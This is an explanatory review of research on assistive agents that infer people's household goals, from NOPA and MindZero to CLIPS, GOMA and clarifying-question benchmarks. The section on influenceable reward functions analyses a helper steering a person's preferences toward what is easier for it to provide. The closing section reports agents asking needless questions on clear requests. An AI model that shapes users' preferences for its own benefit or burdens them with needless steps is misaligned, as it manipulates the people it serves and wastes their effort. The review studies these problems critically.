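A helper that knew the true goal from the start achieved an average speedup of 1.29, equivalent to finishing the task in about 44% of the usual steps. Two equally fast workers who split the steps evenly would achieve a speedup of 1, but a helper can exceed that if it starts closer to some of the objects.

Among the helpers that had to infer the goal, NOPA gave the highest speedup. Puig and colleagues compared it with four others:

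- One planned for whichever goal the network rated most likely, which was the best approach from the original Watch-And-Help.
- Another used NOPA's hypotheses, made a plan for each, and took the most common first action.
- A third borrowed the idea of empowerment from Du and colleagues. It sampled goals without regard to what the person was doing, and pursued the subgoal that most of them shared.
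- The last chose a random goal at the start and kept to it.

The second of these made the same inferences as NOPA but did worse, so good hypotheses about the goal aren't enough. It probably did worse because plans that all involve a plate can start with different errands, and a vote on the first step then misses the plate.

Puig and colleagues also tested NOPA with parts removed. Without the check against the person's actions, the helper took much longer to reach an accurate guess, and the speedup fell significantly. The helper also did much worse when random goals replaced the network's proposals. Keeping several hypotheses made a bigger difference when the network was trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000, as expected when any single guess is less reliable. Letting the helper put things back improved the speedup only slightly, but without this ability, it made 11.2% more unnecessary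 changes to the apartment.

Ten people then did tasks from 10 of the test episodes, for 40 trials in all. They worked alone or with one of three helpers, without knowing which. NOPA again did best, ahead of the helper that followed the most likely goal and the one that followed a random goal. Its speedup with real people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person, but with only 10 episodes to compare, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

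### Learning without being told the goal

Patel and Chernova point out that methods like NOPA need a full list of possible goals and records of what people were trying to do in the past. A simulator can supply both, but in a real home someone would have to label the recordings or keep asking. *MindZero* trains a language model to infer goals without such labels. The model observes what the person has done so far, proposes several goals $g_i$, and assigns each a probability $q_i$. Its reward is

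$$R=\sum_i q_i\log\big(P(\text{actions}\mid g_i)\,P(g_i)\big)-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

The first sum is higher when the model gives most of its probability to goals that are plausible in themselves and explain the person's actions. The second part is the entropy of the model's answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly.

The earlier example of the wine cupboard, with even odds at the start and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for opening it, shows why both are needed. If the person opens that cupboard and the model proposes just wine glasses and water glasses, it earns the following:

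| Probability the model gives to wine glasses | Reward | Reward without the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| 0.8 | −0.69 | −1.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.92 | −1.61 |

The full reward is highest at 0.8, the probability given by Bayes' rule. So the model learns to give roughly the right probabilities even though nobody tells it what the person wanted. Without the entropy term, the reward would be highest when the model gave one goal a probability of 1.

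For household tasks, a larger language model estimates how likely the person's actions are under each goal and how plausible each goal is. Without the plausibility estimate, a goal such as wanting every object in the apartment could score well, because it would explain almost anything the person did.

*MindZero* tests this on tasks from Online Watch-And-Help, using NOPA's method for choosing subgoals and changing only the source of the hypotheses.

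| Source of the hypotheses | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% |

The training raised the score of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.7% to 17.4%. It did little for the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which reached only 4.3%. Llama-3.2-3B couldn't write its answers in the required format, so the researchers first had it imitate a larger model's answers, and it seems to have learned the larger model's bad guesses too.

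Removing parts of the training confirmed that staying uncertain matters. Without the entropy term, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 5.2%. A model that proposed only one goal at a time reached 10.3%. Leaving out the plausibility check reduced the speedup only to 17.0%.

The larger models answered without extended reasoning because the helper had to act in real time. In a separate test with questions about people's beliefs and goals in simulated homes, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 65% to 73.5%. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since, so general-purpose models may be able to do better than 9.4% and 17.7%.

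The 19.1%, or 0.191, and the oracle's 1.29 are calculated with the same formula but come from different tests, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of how far helpers have to go. *MindZero* uses 16 test episodes instead of 100, leaves out the snack task, and runs on a newer version of the simulator. One of its two test apartments also appears in the training data. Most importantly, its helper can't see the whole apartment, while NOPA's can. *MindZero* gives no figure for a helper that knows the goal under these conditions, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from wrong guesses about the goal and how much from having to search for things.

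Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then did four of the test tasks, alone and with three different helpers. The average speedup was 19.7% with the MindZero model, 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash, and 2.6% with the untrained Qwen3-4B. On one task, people took 47 steps alone and 58 with the untrained model's help. The trial is good evidence that MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash can help real people in a simulator. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they help equally well, because the standard errors were calculated from four task averages and Gemini-3-Flash was ahead on three of the four tasks.

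### Help the person doesn't need

All the helpers described so far aim to do as much of the job as they can. In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this can make people feel less capable, especially those who are older or have a disability. Their helper tries to infer both what the person wants and what they can't do. When setting the table, for example, someone who can't reach the top shelf may need help getting the wine glasses down but be able to lay them without help.

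The tests use simulated kitchens, where the tasks are making breakfast, making coffee and putting things away. A simulated person may have trouble reaching high places, lifting heavy objects, opening or closing things, or switching appliances on or off. During training, the helper earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals, such as opening the microwave, but loses 30 if the person could have done it alone, for a net loss of 10. If *c* is the probability that the person can't manage alone, helping earns 20 − 30(1 − *c*) points on average before other penalties, so the helper should step in when *c* is above one third.

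When Cao and colleagues applied this penalty from the start, the pair completed only 18% of tasks, apparently because the helper never properly learned how to help. When they let the helper learn the tasks first and then added the penalty, the pair completed 48%, about the same as with equally long training and no penalty. But the score for how much of the help was necessary rose from 0.455 to 0.498. In one example, the person couldn't open the microwave. The helper trained without the penalty opened it and later switched it off, while the one trained with the penalty opened it and left the rest to the person.

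A helper that knew the person's true goal did better on both measures, with 59% of tasks completed and a necessity score of 0.61. So some unwanted help may come from misreading the goal, as well as from underestimating the person. The test left out every case in which the person could finish alone, so it doesn't show whether the helper would avoid stepping in when no help is needed.

The 30-point penalty is a guess about how real people would feel, because none took part. Knowing what a person can do narrows down where they might need help, but not how much help they want. Someone who can lay the glasses may still be glad of help when guests are at the door, while someone who can't reach them may prefer to use a stool.

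*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a helper can hold back, this time when the person is wrong about where something is. For example, if a man is wrong about where an apple is, the helper should leave him alone while he is busy with something else. Once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the helper should bring it to him from the fridge.

Even the best method, which keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person believes those things are, achieved a precise intervention rate of only 36.6% and a task accuracy of 14.4%. Models that chose an action directly from what they saw stayed below 12.1% and 3.8% on the same measures. So a helper that can shorten a chore may still be poor at judging when to step in.

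### What speedup misses

Speedup does reflect something people notice. In the *Watch-And-Help* trials, 12 participants rated how well each helper knew the goal, how helpful it was, and whether they would trust it. Their ratings agreed with the measured performance. However, one of the three helpers pursued a random goal and often undid their work, so it was easy to tell that it was worse. The agreement is weaker evidence that speedup can distinguish between two competent helpers when one of them is annoying.

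The formula counts only the time until the task is finished. Suppose someone needs 60 steps to set a table alone. If a slow helper does half the work and the job still takes 60 steps, the speedup is 0, even though the person is free to talk to guests for 30 of them. Speedup also doesn't measure the state of the rest of the home, which is why NOPA's tendency to put things back barely affected its score.

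Averaging speedups can also hide harm. If a helper cuts one evening's work from 60 steps to 30, the speedup is 1. If it doubles the next evening's work from 60 steps to 120, the speedup is −0.5. The average of 0.25 looks like useful help, but the person has taken 150 steps over the two evenings instead of 120. This happens because speedup has no upper limit but can never fall below −1. Also reporting the total number of steps and the share of evenings on which the helper added work would be safer.

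Patel and Chernova propose a broader measure, which compares outcomes with and without the robot. They add up the change in the value of everything the person gets done and subtract the change in the burden on the person. It therefore counts as a benefit if the robot waters plants the person would have forgotten, or frees an hour for something else. The burden can include boredom, tiredness and having a robot in the way, and it can be lower for a chore the person enjoys. A simulator can count the steps and time needed to lay three glasses. The burden is much harder to measure, because a researcher has to decide, for example, how much the person minded someone else laying them.

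## Tests in which the person changes course

The simulated people in Online Watch-And-Help keep the same goal until the task is finished. Real people sometimes change their minds halfway through, and a helper that is confident about the old goal can then get in the way. Detecting the change is difficult because actions toward a new goal can look just like mistakes in pursuing the old one.

### One open cupboard, four explanations

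Suppose a person has been setting the table for wine and then opens the cupboard where the water glasses are.

| Explanation | What the person probably does next | What the helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Change of goal: the guests are driving, so tonight they need water glasses | Carries water glasses to the table | Bring water glasses tonight |
| Slip: they opened the wrong door | Closes it and opens the other one | Keep bringing wine glasses |
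| New route to the same goal: they want the tray in that cupboard to carry the wine glasses | Takes the tray to the wine glasses | Put wine glasses on the tray |
| Change of taste: they have gone off wine | Carries water glasses to the table, tonight and on later evenings | Bring water glasses tonight and start tomorrow with different odds |

The person's next action often rules out a mistake or a new route to the same goal. But a change of goal and a change of preferences can look the same for a whole evening, and the helper may need several days to tell them apart.

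### Allowing for a switch

Bayes' rule in its usual form treats the goal as fixed. Suppose the helper is 98% sure that the person wants wine glasses when the person switches to water glasses. Each action after that is four times as likely from someone who wants water glasses as from someone who wants wine glasses. The table gives the helper's probability that the person wants water glasses, both when the helper assumes a 10% chance of a switch at each step and when it assumes no switching.

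| Actions since the switch | Fixed goal | 10% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

The longer the fixed-goal helper has been watching, the slower it is to recognise a change of goal. If it started at even odds and saw ten actions that each favoured wine glasses 4 to 1, it would need eleven equally strong actions favouring water glasses before it judged them more likely. The helper that allows for switching needs only two, because evidence of this strength can never raise its belief in wine glasses above about 0.96.

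It uses this formula:

$$b_t(g)\propto P(a_t\mid g)\sum_{g'}P(g\mid g')\,b_{t-1}(g')$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the belief in goal $g$ after action $a_t$, and $P(g\mid g')$ is the probability that someone who wanted $g'$ a step ago now wants $g$. Before the person does anything, the belief in water glasses rises from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116. The first action multiplies the odds by four, which raises the belief to 0.34.

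A helper that allows for changes of goal is also misled more by a slip. If the person still wants wine glasses but opens the wrong cupboard by mistake, the fixed-goal helper's belief in wine falls from 0.98 to 0.92, while the other helper's falls to 0.66. Using the earlier step values for right and wrong glasses, the other helper would estimate that asking a question saves 3.4 steps, before subtracting the burden of asking, compared with only 0.8 for the fixed-goal helper. It is therefore more likely to interrupt the person unnecessarily. When the person's next action favours wine glasses again, its belief in wine recovers only to 0.87.

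Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, used this formula with a 10% chance of switching. Twelve people who had never operated a robot arm steered one towards objects with a joystick. In some trials they changed target midway and pressed a button to mark the change. When they switched, a common fixed-goal method was often wrong with high confidence, and the best switching method gave significantly higher probability to the true target. However, the two methods did not differ significantly in how often they were right, and the fixed-goal method generally identified the target sooner. The switching method also used the joystick commands as evidence, so its advantage may not come only from allowing for switches.

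People watching someone else also seem to allow for changes of goal. In the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a changing-goal model and 0.82 with a fixed-goal model. In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path before judging the dot's earlier goal, and the correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. A rule that used only the latest movement did nearly as well as the changing-goal model, with correlations of 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. In the first experiment, the rule failed mainly when the latest movement was ambiguous but the earlier path was informative, which is a reason to give old evidence less weight without discarding it.

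### How often do people switch?

If the chance of changing goals is 10% per step, a person keeps the same goal for ten steps only 35% of the time. That is probably too low for a person setting a table, if a step is as short as walking across the kitchen. The right figure also depends on how often the helper updates its belief. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses a 99% chance of keeping the same intention, but its robot updates 30 times a second, which works out to a change about every three seconds on average.

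This suits the task, in which a person moves quickly between parts that the robot then pushes together. The robot registers a new location only when its probability has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds, so it ignores a hand that passes over a part on its way elsewhere. The robot also checks for its own mistakes. If it has started moving towards someone who seemed to want to guide it by hand, and the hand then heads elsewhere for more than a second, it goes back to its previous work. A table-setting helper could likewise keep updating its belief about what the person wants, but wait for a second sign before putting down what it is carrying.

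The formula also needs to specify which goals people switch to. Jain and Argall divide the 10% equally among the other goals. With twelve possible tables, a switch that only replaces wine glasses with water glasses gets the same probability, under 1%, as a switch to a completely different table. It would be more realistic to favour tables with the same number of settings and the same location as the current one. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) similarly uses separate probabilities for a robot arm changing how to grasp an object and changing to a different object. A helper could likewise treat a detour for a tray as a new route to the same goal.

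Some methods still assume that the person's goal is fixed when they update their estimate of it. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines an operator's hand commands and gaze to infer a target, but its update has no term for the operator switching targets.

### Working out which past actions still count

The switching formula gradually discounts everything the person did earlier, including work that still serves the new goal. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose and colleagues try to keep the useful part. Their robot has a list of goals and many plans for reaching them. Suppose it uses the twelve table settings, and the person has laid forks, plates and a wine glass before picking up a water glass.

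1. The robot keeps up to three candidate histories. Each is a selection of the person's past actions that could all serve one goal, and the robot adds every new action to all of them.
2. It compares each history with the stored plans. If at least one history fits a plan, it assumes that the goal is the same. If none fits, it concludes that the goal has changed. None of the twelve settings has both kinds of glass, so the water glass signals a change.
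3. It then looks for earlier actions that could still be relevant. It drops the ones that appear in the fewest plans until the rest could serve the same goal as the newest action. Every setting needs forks and plates but only half need wine glasses, so the robot drops the wine glass and keeps the rest.
4. It looks up to three turns ahead and prefers actions that would serve many of the remaining goals. Once the robot has done this shared work, the person has to turn to what Ghose and colleagues call "differentiating actions", which serve only a few goals and so reveal which one they want.

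Step 2 can't detect a switch to water glasses before the person touches any glass, but this does little harm. A slip is more of a problem because it can look like a change of goal. Step 3 always keeps the newest action, so the robot may briefly take the mistake as a clue to the new goal.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. Any recipe could be the first goal and any of the other 29 the second, which gives 870 pairs. The average task took 28.7 steps without mistakes. The tests used three kinds of simulated person: one who never changed goal, one who changed once and made no mistakes, and one who changed once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. The results are averages over three trials.

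Ghose and colleagues' main comparison was with Jain and Argall's method, adapted for cooking. They also included two methods designed for fixed goals. One steers the person towards informative decisions, and the other chooses actions that should give the robot the most information.

When the person kept the same goal, the new method and Jain and Argall's both made their last wrong guess about halfway through, earlier than the other two methods. When the person changed goals, the new method settled on the correct recipe sooner than the others and was right more of the time, whether or not the person made mistakes. It added few extra steps with all three kinds of person. It also made its first correct guess quickly after a switch, but that is weaker evidence because a robot can guess the right recipe by luck.

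The results support the combination of remembering useful actions and drawing out the new goal. They don't show how much each part contributed, because the experiment compared complete methods. The simulated people also followed the same 30 recipes that the robot had stored, so the test was easier than helping in a real kitchen, where people improvise.

The only test on a physical robot was a demonstration with one of the researchers as the person. The researcher started a berry smoothie, and the robot fetched yogurt and a glass. The researcher then switched to a fruit parfait, putting the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. The robot detected the change, fetched oatmeal and added fruit. Given the same actions, Jain and Argall's method didn't detect the change until the final step. A guess counted as correct if the recipe was among the robot's top three. The demonstration shows that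 the method can run on a real robot, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for someone at home, because the researcher knew how the robot works.

### What the cooking test leaves out

The robot needs a complete list of possible goals. If making a sandwich weren't on the list, the robot might detect that someone had abandoned the smoothie but not that they were now making a sandwich.

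The person and robot also take turns, and neither can wait, although a real helper would often do well to pause when the person does something odd. They also can't repeat an action, so they can't lay three plates one at a time. This restriction makes it easier to get the person to reveal the goal, because the person can't do anything the robot has already done. In a real home, someone could keep laying forks and reveal nothing about the glasses.

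Each simulated person changed goal at most once. Ghose and colleagues set this limit to keep the trials comparable. The method doesn't require it, but the test doesn't show how well the method works when someone switches from wine to water and back. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), which studies a robot sharing a workspace with another agent, also allows only one switch.

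Sometimes the person announces the change. In a demonstration in *Ludi0.1* (2026), a humanoid robot is reaching for a Coke when the user says that Chloe, who will be drinking it, prefers Pepsi, and the robot brings Pepsi instead. The robot doesn't have to infer the new goal, but it still has to revise its plan. *MotorMind* (2026) reports 60% success when the instruction changed partway through a task, compared with 90% when the instruction stayed the same and the object or its destination moved. The tasks were different, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. *CIRRA* (2026) introduces a text-based benchmark for revising household plans when new requests arrive, and reports finding no earlier benchmark dedicated to the problem.

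### When somebody else gets in the way

A helper may also have to change what it is doing when the person's goal hasn't changed. For example, a guest may stand in front of the wine cupboard or take a glass from the table. If the helper treats the guest's actions as the person's, it could wrongly conclude that the person no longer wants wine glasses.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *COMMET*, study how a robot can detect such disturbances. They distinguish four kinds:

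- the object the robot needs is missing
- somebody else talks to the robot or gives it orders
- somebody else is using the space or object it needs
- something is in the wrong state, such as a closed door or a full container.

Their system first looks for similar cases in a stored collection. If it finds no close match, it uses a vision-language model that they trained on 1,535 of their 1,759 examples. On the remaining examples, the larger version of the system was right 87% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without this training. The difference was greatest for actual conflicts, where the scores were 77% and 50%. The stored collection reduced the average time from 2.0 to 1.8 seconds but did not change the trained model's accuracy.

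These figures may overstate how useful the system would be in a home, because more than two in five of the test cases were conflicts. If only one check in 20 involved a conflict, the system would correctly identify about 39 conflicts in 1,000 checks but also raise about 48 false alarms, because it was right in only 95% of normal cases. The false alarms would be tiresome if the robot stopped for each one.

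The right response also depends on the household. If someone is washing their hands when the robot needs the sink, it could wait, use another sink, ask them to move, or check with its user. Li and colleagues ask users to choose a response in 20 situations and rate each one's urgency. GPT-4o then predicts which responses those users would want in new situations. The paper gives no results for these predictions, so it is better evidence about detecting a conflict than about resolving one politely.

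### Does drawing out a goal change it?

Arranging the work so that the person has to reveal their goal also steers them. This may do little harm if they have already decided. But suppose they haven't thought about glasses, and the helper quickly sets out everything else. The person grabs the nearest water glasses because the guests are waiting. They might have remembered the wine with another five minutes. The helper would record the choice as a preference it had discovered, though it had helped to create that preference.

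Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse a more serious version of this problem, in which an AI system benefits from changing what people want. They count a system as influencing someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

Suppose water glasses are easier to fetch, so a helper starts bringing them to someone who prefers wine glasses. On the first evening, the person takes 4 extra steps as a result. They then get used to water glasses, and the helper saves them 2 steps on each later evening. If we judge each evening by the person's taste at the time, the helper has made up for the extra steps by the third evening and is ahead from the fourth. If we judge every evening by the person's original taste, the change was a mistake.

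Judging the helper by the person's current tastes can reward it for making them easier to please, while using their original tastes can hold them to a preference they have good reason to abandon. Waiting for the person's final opinion may be worse, because it rewards the helper for winning them over by any means. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. Making the helper consider only immediate results doesn't solve the problem either, because some kinds of influence improve those results right away.

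The best reply to the objection is that influence isn't always bad, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose allowing influence when it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no help under every set of preferences they might come to have.

This standard gives sensible results for one place setting. Fetching the plate passes, and so does bringing one glass of each kind, because both save steps whichever glass the person wants. Bringing only a water glass fails because it makes extra work for someone who wants wine. The helper may do the shared work first and let the person reveal the rest, as long as the help benefits them more than being hurried into a choice harms them. But the standard is strict. If putting away a wrong glass took 14 steps instead of 4, the helper could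 bring the plate but no glasses, however sure it was of which glass the person wanted.

The cooking test can't show whether the robot influenced people's goals, because the experiment assigned each simulated person their second recipe. Patel and Chernova allow more room for influence, because they instruct the language model that plays the person to avoid wasted effort. The simulated person may therefore keep a wine glass that the robot has put out, even if they had planned to use a water glass. This is a plausible assumption about people rather than a finding.

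A helper can at least avoid reading too much into such acceptance. Suppose it starts out thinking the person is equally likely to want a wine glass or a water glass, and someone who wants a water glass would accept a wine glass half the time to save trouble. If the person keeps the wine glass, the helper should raise its probability that they wanted it from 0.5 to only 0.67. If it instead treats every accepted glass as proof of preference, it will bring more wine glasses, see the person accept more of them, and grow more certain of a preference the person may never have had.

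## Experiments with requests and questions

A person often tells the helper something about the goal, but leaves things out and sometimes asks for the wrong thing. For example, someone laying a table may ask for a particular wine glass without noticing that it is cracked.

### Asking for a broken cup

Martin and Olson (2013), in *When Kids Know Better*, studied how three-year-olds respond when someone asks for an object that won't serve her purpose. An experimenter asked a child to pass her an object for a particular task, such as a cup for pouring water. Sometimes the object she pointed to was faulty, such as a cup with a hole in the bottom, and a working one was also within reach. According to the BPS Research Digest (2013), the 19 children in the first study handed over the requested object in 97.4% of trials when it worked, but in only 31.6% when it didn't. In the remaining trials with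 a faulty object, they gave her the working one, often explaining why.

The children might have preferred intact objects, so Martin and Olson ran two more studies. When the experimenter wanted to throw the objects away, children tended to pass whatever she asked for, broken or not. They also gave her the cup with the hole when she wanted to cut a circle in play dough with it. So they seem to have judged the cup by what she wanted to do with it. However, she had told them her purpose, which a helper at the table usually has to infer.

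Children also expect this kind of help from others. In *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, Yang and Liberman (2025) told children aged 3 to 12 about a character who asks another for a cup without knowing it is broken. An intact cup was also available. When the character wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children predicted that the other character would hand over the intact cup, compared with 31 of 74 when either cup would do. In a second study, the character always wanted water, but 75 of 120 children predicted that an enemy would hand over the broken cup. Children can expect someone who doesn't wish a person well to follow that person's request literally.

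In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, five-year-olds gave fruit snacks to someone who had asked for chocolate that would make them sick, but didn't give carrots in place of what the person had asked for. One explanation is that a substitute should still give the person some of what they wanted. By that standard, a helper may replace a cracked wine glass with an intact one, but shouldn't bring a water glass because it thinks the person drinks too much.

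### Reading a request as part of a plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a helper called CLIPS that interprets a request together with what the person has been doing. It works as follows:

1. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan, which covers what both the person and the helper would do to reach it.
2. It assumes that the person mentions only some of the plan, because long requests take effort. In the household problems, it treats a request as naming up to four of the objects the helper should fetch.
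3. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to use these words if they had those steps in mind.
4. CLIPS combines this with the probability of the person's actions under each goal, and updates its belief.
5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals.

In simplified form, the update is

$$P(g\mid \text{actions},u)\propto P(g)\,P(\text{actions}\mid g)\sum_c P(u\mid c)\,P(c\mid g)$$

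Here $u$ is the wording of the request and $c$ is a selection of steps from the plan for goal $g$. CLIPS uses the language model only to compute $P(u\mid c)$. It treats the person's actions as evidence, but not its own, which avoids the self-observation error.

In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. The table-setting problems have twelve possible goals: one to four settings, each with a plate alone, a plate and cutlery, or a plate, cutlery and a bowl. The three plates make one or two settings unlikely, and the request makes plates alone unlikely, which leaves four goals.

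Suppose these four are equally likely at the start, and the person is equally likely to name any selection of the kinds of object still missing. If only forks and knives are missing, the person could name the forks, the knives or both, so the probability of naming both is 1/3. With three kinds missing there are seven possible selections, and with four there are fifteen.

| Goal | Still missing | Probability of naming just forks and knives | Helper's belief |
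|---|---|---|---|
| Three settings with cutlery | Forks, knives | 1/3 | 0.49 |
| Four settings with cutlery | Plate, forks, knives | 1/7 | 0.21 |
| Three settings with cutlery and bowls | Forks, knives, bowls | 1/7 | 0.21 |
| Four settings with cutlery and bowls | Plate, forks, knives, bowls | 1/15 | 0.10 |

The helper should bring three forks and three knives, because all four goals require them. The probability that the person needs a fourth fork is about 0.31. If fetching a fork saves 6 steps when it is needed and adds 4 when it isn't, as with the glasses, fetching the fourth would add about 0.9 steps on average, so the helper should leave it in the drawer.

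In another set of problems, some goals pair wine with wine glasses and others pair juice with water glasses. If someone has just put wine on the table and asks for "two glasses", the helper can infer from the wine that they want wine glasses.

### How well CLIPS did

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 25 household problems and 30 problems in a gridworld, a simple grid-based game. In the gridworld, the person wants one of four gems, and the helper can fetch keys and unlock doors. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions, and with literal helpers that interpreted the request without considering the person's goal. The plan lengths below are relative to CLIPS, so 1.33 means a plan one third longer.

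| Helper | Household: probability given to true goal | Household: plan length | Gridworld: probability given to true goal | Gridworld: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 1.68 |
| Literal | – | 1.48 | – | about 1.55 |

In some problems, two goals fitted everything the person had said and done, so no helper could have given the true goal a probability of 1 every time. CLIPS could still help in these cases. In one gridworld problem with two red doors, the person asked the helper to unlock a red door, and CLIPS chose the one that led to both gems the person might have wanted. In another, the person asked for one red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both.

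One hundred people in the United States also judged which gems the person might want and how the robot should help in 15 gridworld problems each. CLIPS's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with their average judgments about the goal and 0.96 with those about how to help. This is good evidence that CLIPS interprets requests much as human onlookers do, at least in the gridworld. The study didn't include such judgments for the household problems.

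GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, did much worse on the gridworld, where it assigned the true goal a probability of 0.29. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because a newer general-purpose model inferred household goals well enough to help real people in the MindZero tests.

The main reason to be cautious about CLIPS is that the simulated person behaved much as CLIPS assumed, following a joint plan and changing course only when the plan became impossible or the helper clearly wasn't following it. Real people may ask for help before they have decided who will do what. In these tests, CLIPS also stopped updating its belief after the last request, so it couldn't learn from what the person did next.

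The short list of goals made the problems easier too. Suppose there are only two diners, and the third plate is for bread. This goal isn't on the list of twelve, so the helper in the worked example is certain that the person needs a third fork. If the list included this goal, with the same starting odds as the other four, the probability that the person needs a third fork would be 0.67. Fetching the fork would still be worthwhile on average, but the helper would have reason to watch for signs that the person didn't need it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal, plan and possible request becomes impractical as their number grows.

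### Knowing when to speak

Unlike CLIPS, the helper in *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) can speak to the person. It does so when it expects that something one of them doesn't know will affect the task. For example, if the person is searching the fridge for plates that are on the coffee table, the helper tells them where the plates are. It can also ask where something is when the answer would change its plan.

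To decide whether to share a fact, GOMA predicts what the person will do with and without it, calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, and subtracts a fixed penalty for speaking. Suppose the person is looking for wine glasses in one of two cupboards, and would go to the correct one 95% of the time if told where the glasses are. If they would otherwise be equally likely to try either cupboard, the divergence is 0.49. If they would have gone to the correct one 90% of the time anyway, it is only 0.02. With a penalty of 0.2, GOMA would speak in the first case but not in the second. It would also not tell the person where the salmon is, because knowing that wouldn't change what they do.

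This score measures how much the person's plan would change, not how much time they would save. In the example, it is 0.49 whether the cupboards are side by side or in different rooms. A helper that weighed expected benefit would be more willing to speak when the cupboards are in different rooms.

In simulated apartments, GOMA achieved a speedup of 55.8%. Ying and colleagues also tested it in a version of Overcooked where the two cooks were in separate rooms. Their score counted steps, messages and a penalty for food that went cold, so lower was better. It was 58 with GOMA and 65 with a silent helper. A helper that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked about the person's progress scored 72, so its messages did more harm than good by this measure.

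Twelve people then did household tasks in the simulator, once alone and once with each of four assistants. They rated how helpful each assistant was, how well it understood their goal, how useful its messages were, and whether it communicated more than necessary. Ying and colleagues report that GOMA did best on all four ratings. Participants thought the assistant that shared facts without considering their goal talked too much. They stopped paying attention to it, and it did no better than the silent assistant.

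Another assistant inferred goals by the same method as GOMA but reported only on its own search. Participants felt that GOMA understood their goal but that this assistant didn't. People may therefore judge how well a helper understands them partly by what it tells them.

The experiment was small, and each person used each assistant only once. Each of the 20 scenarios had three trials, so none covered all five conditions, and some of the differences between conditions may reflect how hard the scenarios were. The experiment also can't show whether people would still welcome GOMA's remarks after a month.

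GOMA's questions are about where things are or how the work is going. It doesn't ask which glasses the person wants.

### Asking which cup

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot asks about the goal. The person says something like "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but there are several cups. The robot has to find them and ask yes-or-no questions about colour, size or location. A language model that is told which cup is right answers the questions.

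The researchers trained a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for asking useful questions and making progress on the task. They compared it with the same model trained to imitate successful examples, and with GPT-4o. "New homes" are scenes the trained models hadn't seen, and "harder requests" also require more questions than the training requests did.

| Helper | New homes: success | Questions asked for each one needed | Harder requests: success | Questions asked for each one needed |
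|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| Imitation | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o using camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with a full written map and examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |

In new homes, the most successful helpers asked more than twice as many questions as necessary. When Ramrakhya and colleagues trained models that were allowed to ask more questions, the models succeeded more often and asked more questions. GPT-4o's success in new homes fell from 96.2% to 61.8% when it had the same examples but only a partial map. Much of the difficulty therefore came from finding the cups rather than working out what to ask.

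The yes-or-no format also increases the number of questions. With four cups of different colours, a robot that asks about one colour at a time may need three questions, while a robot that can ask "which colour?" needs only one. The trials are therefore a better test of whether a robot can learn to resolve an ambiguity than of how many questions it would need at home.

### Questions nobody needed

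A helper can also ask questions when the request is already clear. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) tested smart-home agents on 50 tasks, counting a question as a success only if the agent needed the answer. An existing agent succeeded on 42.86% of the clear tasks and asked needless questions in over half of them. The paper's new agent succeeded on 71.43%. Both succeeded on 75% of the ambiguous tasks, so the improvement on clear tasks didn't come from skipping necessary questions. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 50 tasks.

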